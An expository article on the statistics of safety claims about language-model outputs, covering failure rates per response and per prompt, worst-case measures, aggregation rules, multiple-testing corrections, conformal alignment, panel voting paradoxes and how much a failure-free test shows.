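# Safety claims about sets of model outputs: single outputs, rates and worst cases

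## What it means to call a set of outputs safe

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and writes another text, called the response. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers test the safety of these models by collecting responses and judging them one at a time. They then publish a claim about the whole collection, such as that no response was harmful or that one in a thousand was. These claims differ in meaning and require different evidence, and the same data can refute one without refuting another.

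Each safety judgement is about one output, which is a single response or, if the model works as an agent that takes many steps with tools such as a web browser, one complete run. An output that lacks the safety property in question is a failure. The judge that decides this may be a person, a classifier or a second language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 0 or 1. They distinguish it from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's reading of a company's usage policy. The judge can disagree with the criterion, and its mistakes then affect every count based on its verdicts.

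### Why the same prompt gives different responses

A model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual rule, in which $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called temperature:

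$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model chooses between two tokens with scores 2 and 0, it picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at temperature 1, 73% of the time at temperature 2, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero. Because each token depends on the ones before it, one unlikely token near the start can turn a refusal into a full answer.

Even at temperature zero, a model running on an ordinary server can give different responses to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation mainly to server load. A server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the scores for possible next tokens and occasionally changes which token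 ranks first. The company's engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and received 80 different responses. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical.

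A verdict on one response is therefore a verdict on one draw. The quantity behind it is the per-prompt failure probability, the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt is a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the name "elicitation probability" for it, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use "query risk". A single response either fails or does not, while the probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It belongs to the prompt only in combination with a particular model, its settings and a judge. (With perfectly reproducible responses at temperature zero, every prompt would have a failure probability of exactly 0 or 1.)

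Angell and colleagues describe safety testing as having two axes: which prompts draw harmful responses, and how the responses to any one prompt are distributed. A test that samples one response to each of a thousand prompts covers much of the first axis but almost none of the second.

### What a rate counts

Every rate has a unit, which may be a response, prompt, conversation, agent run or user. If one of the twenty responses in a conversation is harmful, the failure rate is 5% when the unit is the response and 100% when it is the conversation.

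Published figures mix these units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several zero or near-zero results from developers' own documents. OpenAI's figure is for repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's is a count of tasks, with up to thirty attempts at each. In the report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counts if at least one attempt succeeds, and between 5 and 30 attempts are allowed depending on the challenge's complexity. The paper's audit took only the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it doesn't show how common each practice is, but it does show that these percentages can't be compared directly.

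An at-least-one rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of *k* sampled responses is a failure. It can depend more on *k* than on what is being tested, so it means little unless *k* is known. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. On a Llama 2 model, one method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The experimenters had drawn 392 responses to each prompt for the first method and kept the one that a scoring model ranked highest, but had drawn only one response for the second. With 392 draws, a prompt with a 1% chance of failure per response yields at least one failure 98% of the time, so the gap is poor evidence about which method works better.

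### Five claims

"These outputs are safe" can stand for any of the following.

1. Every output in the judged set is safe (the universal claim).
2. A stated share of the outputs is safe (a rate claim).
3. Each output has at most a stated chance of failing (a chance claim).
4. The worst prompt fails at most a stated share of the time (a worst-prompt claim).
5. The set as a whole has some property (a set-level claim).

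The universal claim, that every output in the set is safe, is the easiest to refute because one failure disproves it. A rate claim can be true even if some outputs fail. It gives the share of outputs that fail, usually as the pooled rate, which is total failures divided by total outputs across all prompts.

A chance claim concerns an output that the model has not yet produced, and its meaning depends on how the prompt is chosen. If prompts come at random from a stream of requests, the chance of failure is an average over that stream. A worst-prompt claim instead concerns the single prompt with the highest failure probability. If no prompt fails more than 1% of the time, the average over any stream of those prompts is also at most 1%. But the average can be 1% even if a few prompts fail every time.

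Jones and colleagues define measures for both ends of this range. Their "worst-query risk" is the highest failure probability among *n* prompts. Their "behavior frequency" is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. This makes it a rate claim with the prompt as its unit, and it leaves out prompts that fail only rarely.

A judge who reads one output at a time cannot check a set-level claim. For example, a hundred reference letters may each be unobjectionable but together praise men more warmly than women.

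### One hundred prompts, ten failures

An invented example shows how much the claims can differ. A tester sends 100 prompts to a model and draws 10 responses to each. A judge that makes no errors finds 10 failures among the 1,000 responses. In layout A, the failures come from ten different prompts. In layout B, they all come from the same prompt.

| Measure | Layout A | Layout B | Decision it serves |
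|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 1% | 1% | How many failures to plan for in traffic that resembles the test |
| At-least-one rate (*k* = 10) | 10% | 1% | How much to fear from people who keep retrying |
| Failure share of the worst prompt | 10% | 100% | Whether some request needs a repair before release |
| Universal claim | false | false | Whether to accept the system where one failure is too many |

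The pooled rate is the same for both layouts, and for some purposes the difference between them doesn't matter. A company that expects a million requests in the same mix should plan for about 10,000 failures with either layout. If the harms simply add up, that number is enough to decide how many reviewers to hire or which of two versions of a model to use.

Someone trying to extract forbidden instructions still succeeds if the model refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Layout A is ten times worse against that person, because ten of its 100 requests produced a failure within ten tries, compared with one in layout B. Layout B is worse on the worst-prompt figure, because a user who asks the one bad question gets a failure every time. But layout B is far easier to repair, since blocking one prompt removes every failure in the test.

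The pooled rate also gives each of the 100 prompts equal weight, but real users will send some prompts more often than others. If the bad prompt in layout B is a question about drug doses that makes up a fifth of actual traffic, a fifth of all responses will be failures. In layout A, if the observed shares hold, no shift in traffic can push the rate above 10%. The worst prompt's figure is therefore worth reporting even to someone who cares only about averages.

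The layouts would also give different results in a smaller test. Suppose the observed shares are the true failure probabilities and the tester draws only one response to each prompt. Layout B then always produces a failure, while layout A produces at least one only 65% of the time, even though the expected number of failures is one in both. Jones and colleagues use "aggregate risk" for the probability of at least one failure when drawing one response to each of *n* prompts.

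In real models too, the average can stay about the same while the spread across prompts changes. Chouldechova and colleagues drew repeated responses from Llama 2 chat models to 100 malicious prompts under 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the at-least-one rate over 49 responses rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to produce a harmful response, while others went from practically no chance of producing one to a small chance, which is often enough for at least one harmful response to appear in 49 draws.

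Official guidance already encourages testers to choose a statistic that suits the decision they face. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It adds that how a tester combines several trials of one item changes what the test measures. The document mainly covers tests of capability and excludes tests of how models are inclined to behave, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

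### Judged outputs and future outputs

Every figure in the table describes 1,000 existing responses, so checking those responses can settle whether the figure is correct, to the extent that the judge is right. But the decisions in the last column concern responses that nobody has seen yet. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the situation to a medical trial. Saying that 65% of the treated patients survived three years is a descriptive claim about those patients, while saying that future patients would do as well is an inferential claim, which needs an argument about how the patients in the trial relate to future patients.

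The gap exists even if the prompts stay the same. Suppose each of the 100 prompts had a true failure probability of 1%. With ten responses to each, we would expect at least one failure on nine or ten prompts, much as in layout A. Layout A's "worst prompt", with an observed failure rate of 10%, may therefore be no worse than the others. Layout B can't be explained this way, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time would almost never fail ten times out of ten. We also don't know that the 90 clean prompts in layout A are safe, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time still gives ten clean responses in a row about 60% of the time.

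*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested the model Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark organised by risk categories drawn from policy documents. One run collected 5 responses per prompt, and a separate run collected 150. The pooled failure rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the short run, 790 had at least one in the long run. Five responses per prompt were therefore enough to estimate how often the model fails on this benchmark, but far too few to identify the prompts on which it can fail. The exact counts call for some caution, because the automated judge agreed with a human scorer on only 80% of a sample of 200 responses.

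Generalizing to new prompts adds a second source of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An estimate for the wider population needs a larger margin of error because the benchmark's questions are themselves a sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the data don't establish whether they differ in general. The publication's examples concern correct answers, but a failure rate on a fixed list of harmful prompts can likewise be read as a result for that list or as an estimate for similar prompts.

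Test sets also differ from deployment in scale. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of prompts while deployed models receive billions a day, so failures too rare for the test will appear in use even if users send exactly the kind of prompt that the testers sent. Finding no failures in a few hundred prompts provides little evidence about rates that low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a test of 520 prompts that produced no harmful responses. Someone who began by considering failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 equally likely should still give the higher rate a probability of about 43% after seeing that result.

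## How judgements of single outputs combine

A claim about a set of outputs depends on a rule that turns a list of verdicts into one number or a yes-or-no answer. If each verdict is either "safe" or "failure" and the rule treats all outputs alike, the result depends only on the number of failures in the list. If the list instead contains graded numbers, such as severity scores or per-prompt failure probabilities, the result can vary more with the choice of rule.

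### What each rule discards

Two invented sets of 100 prompts have known failure probabilities. In the even set, every prompt fails 1% of the time. In the uneven set, 90 prompts never fail, nine fail 5% of the time and one fails 55% of the time.

| Rule | Even set | Uneven set | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: is every prompt below 10%? | yes | no | How many prompts break the limit, and by how much |
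| Any: is some prompt at 10% or above? | no | yes | The same |
| Mean | 1% | 1% | How the failures are spread over prompts |
| Quantile (95th percentile) | 1% | 5% | How bad the prompts above the cut-off are |
| Maximum | 1% | 55% | Every prompt but one |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 1% | 15% | The other 95 prompts, and the spread among the worst five |

The two sets have the same mean but different 95th percentiles. However, the uneven set's 95th percentile would still be 5% if its worst prompt failed every time. At the 90th percentile the ranking reverses, with the uneven set scoring 0% and looking safer than the even one.

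The maximum failure rate depends on a single prompt. Adding prompts to a test can raise it but never lower it, so a maximum over 10,000 prompts isn't comparable with a maximum over 100. The mean of the worst tail, which people in finance call expected shortfall, depends less on any one prompt. In the uneven set, the tail has one prompt that fails 55% of the time and four that each fail 5% of the time, so its mean is 15%. Five prompts that each fail 15% of the time would give the same mean.

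Testers often combine judgements in two steps, first across the outputs for each prompt and then across prompts. For an at-least-one rate, they check whether any output for each prompt was judged unsafe, then calculate the fraction of prompts with at least one such output. For the worst-prompt figure, they average the judgements for each prompt, then take the maximum across prompts.

### The chance that every output is safe

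Let $p_i$ be the chance that output $i$ is a failure. If the outputs are independent, so that learning whether some of them failed tells us nothing about the others, the chances of safety multiply:

$$P(\text{all safe}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

If failures are independent, the chance that 1,000 outputs are all safe, when each is 99.9% likely to be safe, is $0.999^{1000}$, or 36.8%. When the failure probabilities are small, the product is close to $e^{-\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the expected number of failures. A set with one expected failure therefore has about a 37% chance of producing none, whether it contains 1,000 outputs that each have a 0.1% chance of failing or a million that each have a one-in-a-million chance. Uneven failure probabilities lower this figure, as they did for layout B. With one response to each prompt, the uneven set above has only a 28% chance of producing no failure.

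Without independence, the single chances only set limits. The whole set can't be more likely to be safe than its least safe member. In the other direction, the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, because adding them counts every possible failure at least once. Together these give

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_i p_i\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all safe}) \;\le\; \min_i\,(1-p_i)$$

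If each of the 1,000 outputs is 99.9% likely to be safe, the probability that all of them are safe lies between 0 and 99.9%, and both limits are attainable. Suppose that all the outputs pass through one filter, which breaks down for one batch in a thousand. Every output in that batch is unsafe, and every output in the other batches is safe. The whole batch is then 99.9% likely to be safe, just like each output. Suppose instead that a tester hides exactly one unsafe output at a random place in every batch of 1,000 to test the judge. Each output is still 99.9% likely to be safe, but the chance that all of them are safe is zero. The expected number of unsafe outputs per batch is one in both cases, so the pooled rate over many batches can't be used to tell them apart.

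Ordinary sampling is more like the broken filter than the hidden response. Repeated responses to one prompt are independent draws once the model, its settings and the prompt are fixed, but they all share a failure probability that the evaluator doesn't know. Suppose she is 99% sure that a prompt never fails and gives a 1% chance to its failing one time in ten. Her probability of failure for any single response is 0.1%, as before. Her probability that 1,000 responses are all safe is about 99%, because failures occur only in the unlikely scenario, where about 100 of the responses would fail. Uncertainty about a shared failure rate can only raise the probability that every response is safe above what the product rule gives for the same average rate.

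The lower limit is more useful when each output's chance of failing is very small. If each of 1,000 outputs has at most a one in 20,000 chance of failing, the sum is 5%, and the whole set is at least 95% likely to be safe however the outputs depend on each other. If the outputs were assumed to be independent, the chance allowed for each would rise only slightly, to about one in 19,500. The hard part is showing that each chance is that small.

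### Two paradoxes about believing many things at once

The case of the hidden bad response has the same structure as a puzzle the philosopher Henry Kyburg posed about lotteries. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If that is high enough for us to accept that a given ticket will lose, we should accept it of every ticket. But then we have accepted that no ticket will win, while knowing that one will. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold short of certainty, the same problem arises in a large enough lottery.

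Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, found a similar conflict without a lottery. A writer believes each statement in her new book. Readers have always found mistakes in her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. She has good grounds for each of these beliefs, including the one in the preface, but they can't all be true.

The preface paradox is a better model of safety testing, because the number of failures is usually not known in advance. An evaluator who has read 1,000 responses carefully may have good reason to judge each one safe. If audits of her earlier batches always found a few unsafe responses she had missed, she also has good reason to deny that all 1,000 are safe.

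Kyburg responded by giving up, or at least restricting, the rule of conjunction, by which anyone who accepts two statements must also accept them together. But ordinary reasoning combines premises all the time, so later work tries to save part of the rule. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, partly restores it as a "lossy" rule, and Teng (2012) looks for conditions that limit the chance that at least one of the combined statements is wrong. Adding the individual chances of error, as above, gives the simplest such limit. If each statement has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the limit is 0.2% for two statements and 1% for ten. At 1,000 statements the limit is 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

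Another reply keeps conjunction but denies that a high probability is enough for acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* points out that we hesitate to say we know a ticket will lose, however unlikely it is to win, but readily say we know it lost once the winning number is announced, even though the newscaster could have misread it. On this view, a 99.9% probability that an output is safe does not justify accepting that it is safe, so no contradiction arises. The reply works well for the lottery but less well for the preface, because the writer has checked each statement much as we check a ticket against the announced number.

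Makinson's own reply in 1965, which he called tentative, was that the paradox confuses two claims. The example shows that each belief is rational, but it doesn't show that the set of beliefs is rational, and only the second claim would be paradoxical. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the writer has to change some belief if she wants a rational set, and the example gives her no way to work out which one.

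Another reply is to drop yes-or-no acceptance and keep only probabilities. An evaluator can consistently give each output a 99.9% chance of being safe and the whole set, if the outputs are independent, a 36.8% chance. This is probably the most useful reply for a written safety claim, since she can report both numbers. None of the replies lets her be as confident that all the outputs are safe as she is about each one. Someone also still has to make a yes-or-no decision about releasing each output.

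### Two standards for clearing many outputs

Statisticians have long faced a version of this problem when they run many tests at once. Each test starts from a default assumption, called the null hypothesis, and produces a p-value, which is the chance of seeing evidence at least this strong against the null hypothesis if it is true. If each test has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, then 15 independent tests of true null hypotheses have a 54% chance of rejecting at least one.

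To apply this to outputs, let the default be that an output is a failure. Rejecting the default then means clearing the output, and the error to worry about is clearing a failure. Suppose that an evaluator clears $R$ outputs and that $V$ of them are in fact failures. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, compared two ways to limit the damage:

$$\text{familywise error rate} = P(V \ge 1) \qquad\qquad \text{false discovery rate} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{R}\right]$$

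The fraction $V/R$ of cleared outputs that are failures counts as zero if the evaluator clears nothing. With a familywise error rate of 5%, at most one batch in twenty contains any wrongly cleared output, which supports a universal claim about the cleared outputs. A false discovery rate of 5% supports a claim about their failure rate, because it means that $V/R$ averages at most 5% over many batches. A batch with 900 cleared outputs, 45 of them failures, would then be unremarkable.

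The usual way to control the familywise error rate is the Bonferroni correction. For $m$ outputs and a target of $\alpha$, the evaluator clears an output only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. The $m$ chances of error then add up to at most $\alpha$, whatever the dependence between outputs. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure for the false discovery rate is less strict. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and clears the first $k$ outputs. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof that this controls the false discovery rate assumes independent tests.

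Their worked example is a trial of drug treatments in 421 heart attack patients, with 15 comparisons of deaths, bleeding and other events. Nine of the 15 p-values were below 5%, and three met the Bonferroni threshold of 0.33%. The fourth-smallest p-value, for the difference in deaths, was 0.95%. It failed the Bonferroni test but passed the other test, where the fourth threshold is $0.05 \times 4/15$, or 1.3%. So whether the trial supported the claim that the new treatment reduced deaths depended on the choice of standard.

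Benjamini and Hochberg recommend the familywise standard when one mistake is likely to spoil the overall conclusion, and their own standard, which controls the average share of errors, when the conclusion would survive a few mistakes. The same distinction applies to model outputs. If even one set of working instructions for a weapon is unacceptable, the average share of errors is the wrong thing to control. For draft answers that a person will check anyway, the familywise standard would hold back many good drafts for little benefit.

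If every output in a batch is a failure, anything the evaluator clears will be a failure, and she can avoid this only by clearing nothing. A 5% false discovery rate only ensures that she clears something from such a batch at most one time in twenty. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that, because of such batches, no procedure can control the share of failures among cleared outputs in each batch, or the average of that share over only the batches where something is cleared. They therefore chose to control the average over all batches, counting the share as zero when nothing is cleared.

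### Conformal alignment

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, applied the false discovery rate to the outputs of language models and similar systems. They use "alignment" for any desired property of an output, such as agreement with an expert's answer. Their method leaves the outputs as they are and selects some of them to trust:

1. Collect outputs for which a reference answer already settles whether each one has the property, and split them at random into a training part and a calibration part.
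2. Use the training part to fit a simple predictor that scores how likely an output is to have the property.
3. Score the calibration outputs and the new outputs.
4. Give each new output a p-value, by counting the calibration failures that score at least as high.
5. Apply Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to these p-values, release the outputs it clears and send the rest to a person.

The p-value in step 4 is

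$$p_j = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration failures that score at least as high as output } j}{1 + \text{number of calibration outputs}}$$

If four of 499 calibration outputs are failures that score as high as the new output, the p-value is 5/500, or 1%. The false discovery rate stays at or below the target as long as the new outputs are exchangeable with the calibration outputs, which means that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. This limit applies to the average over batches, not to each batch. It holds even if the model or the predictor is poor, though a poor predictor makes the method release fewer outputs.

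Gui and colleagues tested this on 8,000 trivia questions, with answers from two older open-weight models, OPT-13B and Llama 2 13B. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The measured error, averaged over 500 repetitions, stayed within the target. With a 5% target, the method found up to half of Llama's correct answers but almost none of OPT's. About half of OPT's answers were wrong. For comparison, they asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct and released the answers it rated at 95% or more. The error among these answers exceeded the target because the models were overconfident, and this approach also found fewer of the correct answers.

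The guarantee is only as meaningful as the property it covers. In a second test, on chest X-rays, a generated report counted as aligned if at least 12 of 14 automatically extracted labels matched those of a radiologist's report. A released report could therefore be wrong on two findings and still count as aligned. Gui and colleagues note that the automatic labels can differ from a human reader's assessment.

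A few hundred reference examples were enough in both tests, partly because of the choice of error standard. With 499 calibration outputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.2%. If 500 of 1,000 new outputs are good enough to clear, their threshold under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure is 2.5% at a 5% target. The Bonferroni threshold at the same target is 0.005%, which no output could meet without at least 19,999 calibration outputs. In this setting, a universal claim about the released outputs would therefore need about forty times as many labelled examples as a rate claim.

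### When several judges vote

A panel's majority judgements can contradict each other even if every member is consistent and certain. Legal scholars first noticed this in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, the second finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also denies that he is liable.

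List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, generalised the problem. One of their cases has three people who each reject a different one of three conditions. It carries over directly to a panel that reviews three outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Is the set clean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | failure | safe | safe | no |
| Judge 2 | safe | failure | safe | no |
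| Judge 3 | safe | safe | failure | no |
| Majority | safe | safe | safe | no |

A tester who takes the majority label for each output and then counts the failures will find none, even though no judge believes the set is free of failures.

Replacing the majority with another threshold doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can always produce a complete and coherent set of verdicts if it works for every combination of coherent individual verdicts, counts all judges equally, and applies the same standard to every statement.

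Two outputs and three judges are enough to show why. Suppose judge 1 considers both outputs safe, judge 2 only the first, and judge 3 only the second. Exactly two judges then support each of these statements: "output 1 is safe", "output 2 is safe" and "the outputs are not both safe". A rule that treats judges and statements alike has to accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule accepts none, it must accept the opposite of the third statement, that both outputs are safe. But this implies the first statement, which the rule did not accept. With an even number of judges, a tie between a statement and its opposite leads to the same result.

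Every workable rule therefore gives something up. Applied to the three outputs in the table, the main options come out as follows.

| Rule | Verdict on the outputs | Verdict on the set | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each output and derive the set verdict | all safe | clean | The judges' unanimous view of the set |
| Vote only on the set | none | not clean | Any indication of which output to remove |
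| Accept a statement only with a large supermajority | none | not clean | A verdict on every output |
| Clear an output only if no judge flags it | all failures | not clean | Equal treatment of "safe" and "failure" |
| Let one judge decide | one failure | not clean | Equal weight for the judges |

The supermajority rule accepts a statement only if more than $(k-1)/k$ of the judges accept it, where $k$ is the number of statements put to the vote. Fewer than $1/k$ of the judges then reject each accepted statement. Even if no judge dissents twice, the dissenters don't make up the whole panel, so at least one judge agrees with every accepted statement. Since that judge is consistent, the accepted statements are too. But the threshold rises quickly with $k$. Three outputs and the verdict on the set make four statements, so a panel of three must be unanimous. With 1,000 outputs, any panel of up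 to 1,001 judges must be unanimous. List and Pettit expect a group that needs such broad agreement to get little done. This is less of a problem in safety testing, where a tester can send undecided outputs to a second review.

The conflict doesn't arise if the judges differ only in strictness, so that each judge flags everything the more lenient judges flag. With an odd number of judges, the majority then agrees with the middle judge on every statement and is as consistent as she is. List and Pettit describe this as a special case in which the judges line up from left to right. A shared written standard might bring a panel closer to this case, but it can't help if the judges are looking for different things.

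Whether to use majority voting or let a single flag decide depends on why the judges disagree. If three judges each wrongly flag 2% of safe outputs, independently of each other, the single-flag rule rejects about 6% of safe outputs and the majority rule about 0.1%. But if two of the three judges never flag a certain kind of failure because they can't recognise it, the majority rule accepts every instance of it.

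## What a test without failures shows about other outputs

If a test finds no failures and the judge makes no mistakes, none of the outputs the judge read contains a failure. The test is weaker evidence about other outputs, such as the rest of a batch or next month's responses. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how many outputs the tester checked and how she picked them.

### Checking part of a finite set

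Suppose a company has generated 1,000 product descriptions and one is a failure. A tester who reads 100 of them, picked at random, has a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, she would have to read 950.

Several failures are easier to detect than one. If $D$ of $N$ outputs are failures and the tester reads $n$ at random, the chance of a clean result is

$$P(\text{clean}) = \frac{N-n}{N}\cdot\frac{N-n-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-n-D+1}{N-D+1}$$

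If ten of the 1,000 descriptions are failures, a check of 100 finds none of them about 35% of the time. If 29 are failures, that happens less than 5% of the time. A tester who finds no failures can rule out 29 or more with 95% confidence, but there could still be 28 among the 900 descriptions she hasn't read. Her check supports the rate claim that at most 2.8% of the set fails, but gives little support to the universal claim that none of it does.

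### The rule of three

Future outputs don't form a fixed set of which a tester could read a tenth. The usual model instead treats each output as an independent draw with the same failure probability $p$. This suits a test that takes prompts at random from a stream of requests and draws one response to each, in which case $p$ is the average over the stream. The chance that $n$ outputs are all safe is then $(1-p)^n$, and the tester looks for the failure probability at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

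$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 520 outputs without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 0.58% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or one in 174.

The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also covers tests with failures. For $k$ failures in $n$ outputs, the bound is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. One failure in 520 raises it to 0.91%, and two raise it to 1.2%, about twice the bound for none. As *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* points out, a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't establish that the count was zero. Two failures in 520, for example,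 also round to 0%.

The 95% confidence describes the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. If the true rate were above 0.57%, a test of 520 outputs would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%. Calculating that probability requires stating how likely the various rates were before the test.

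### How far a clean result should move belief

Bandana Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, addresses the question of belief in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The main results follow from a few short formulas that readers can check by hand, without having to trust the company.

Kaur compares two candidate failure rates, a higher one and a lower one. The tester starts with some odds on the higher rate and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the observed result under the higher rate divided by its chance under the lower rate. For a clean result on $n$ independent outputs, the ratio is

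$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}}\right)^{n}$$

A model that fails once in 1,000 outputs has a 59.4% chance of producing 520 outputs without a failure, and a model that fails half as often has a 77.1% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, which changes the odds only a little, since a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. The next table gives the results of the formula, and of the matching one for a single failure, for a tester who starts at 50% and runs 520 prompts.

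| Rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after a clean result | Probability of the higher rate after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 21.3% | 35.2% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 43.5% | 60.7% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49.3% | 66.1% |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 49.9% | 66.6% |

As failures get rarer, a clean result becomes less useful for distinguishing between two hypotheses about the failure rate, because it is likely under both. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so a clean result would be surprising. At a rate of about 0.001%, a clean result is expected under either hypothesis. A single failure remains informative, since it is still about twice as likely if the rate is twice as high.

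With 520 prompts and a lower rate that is half the higher one, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 0.133%. The clean result moves the odds further when the higher rate is above that, and less far when it is below. Kaur presents this as a corrective to critics who dismiss safety benchmarks, and notes that at a rate of 1% a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. That comparison is less striking than it sounds, because above about 0.27% even one failure in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, since more failures would be expected at the higher rate. In the first two rows of the table, both results lower the probability. A single failure is evidence for the higher rate, and a clean result is stronger evidence for the lower one, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

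If testers can reproduce a harmful output, the model is able to produce it, whatever the rate. Kaur points out that a test without failures is almost no evidence that a model can't produce a harmful output, since a model that can produce one very rarely will usually not do so in a test.

### The claims ladder and the eight suites

Kaur calls a clean result "false certification" when the model's true failure rate is unacceptable. If that rate is 0.1%, the probability of false certification is 59.4% with the 520 prompts of the AdvBench benchmark, as given above, and 73.1% with the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. Getting it below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. These figures are the chance that a bad model passes, not the chance that a model which passed is bad, which again depends on prior belief.

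The paper's "claims ladder" lists how many clean prompts each kind of claim requires. The shifts in odds are towards a rate half as high as the one in the column heading.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds shift by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
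| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testing for a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many prompts. The row a tester needs depends on the decision. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, a test without failures has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of 1% and more than 92,000 at 0.01%.

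The ladder depends on two choices. The first is the maximum size of a test. Kaur assumes that no test can exceed 100,000 independent trials, and concludes that for rates below about 14 in a million no feasible benchmark can shift the odds even by a factor of 2. That limit is a guess about budgets, and a larger budget would lower the boundary. The second choice is to compare each rate with one half as high. Shifting the odds tenfold between a rate of 0.1% and a rate of zero takes only 2,302 clean prompts, half the number in the table.

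Kaur then compares eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a failure rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%, since the largest contains 2,100. The suites do worse at comparing two models. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the chance that a test detects the difference is 14.9% with the smallest suite, 22.6% with AdvBench and 59.3% with the largest. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

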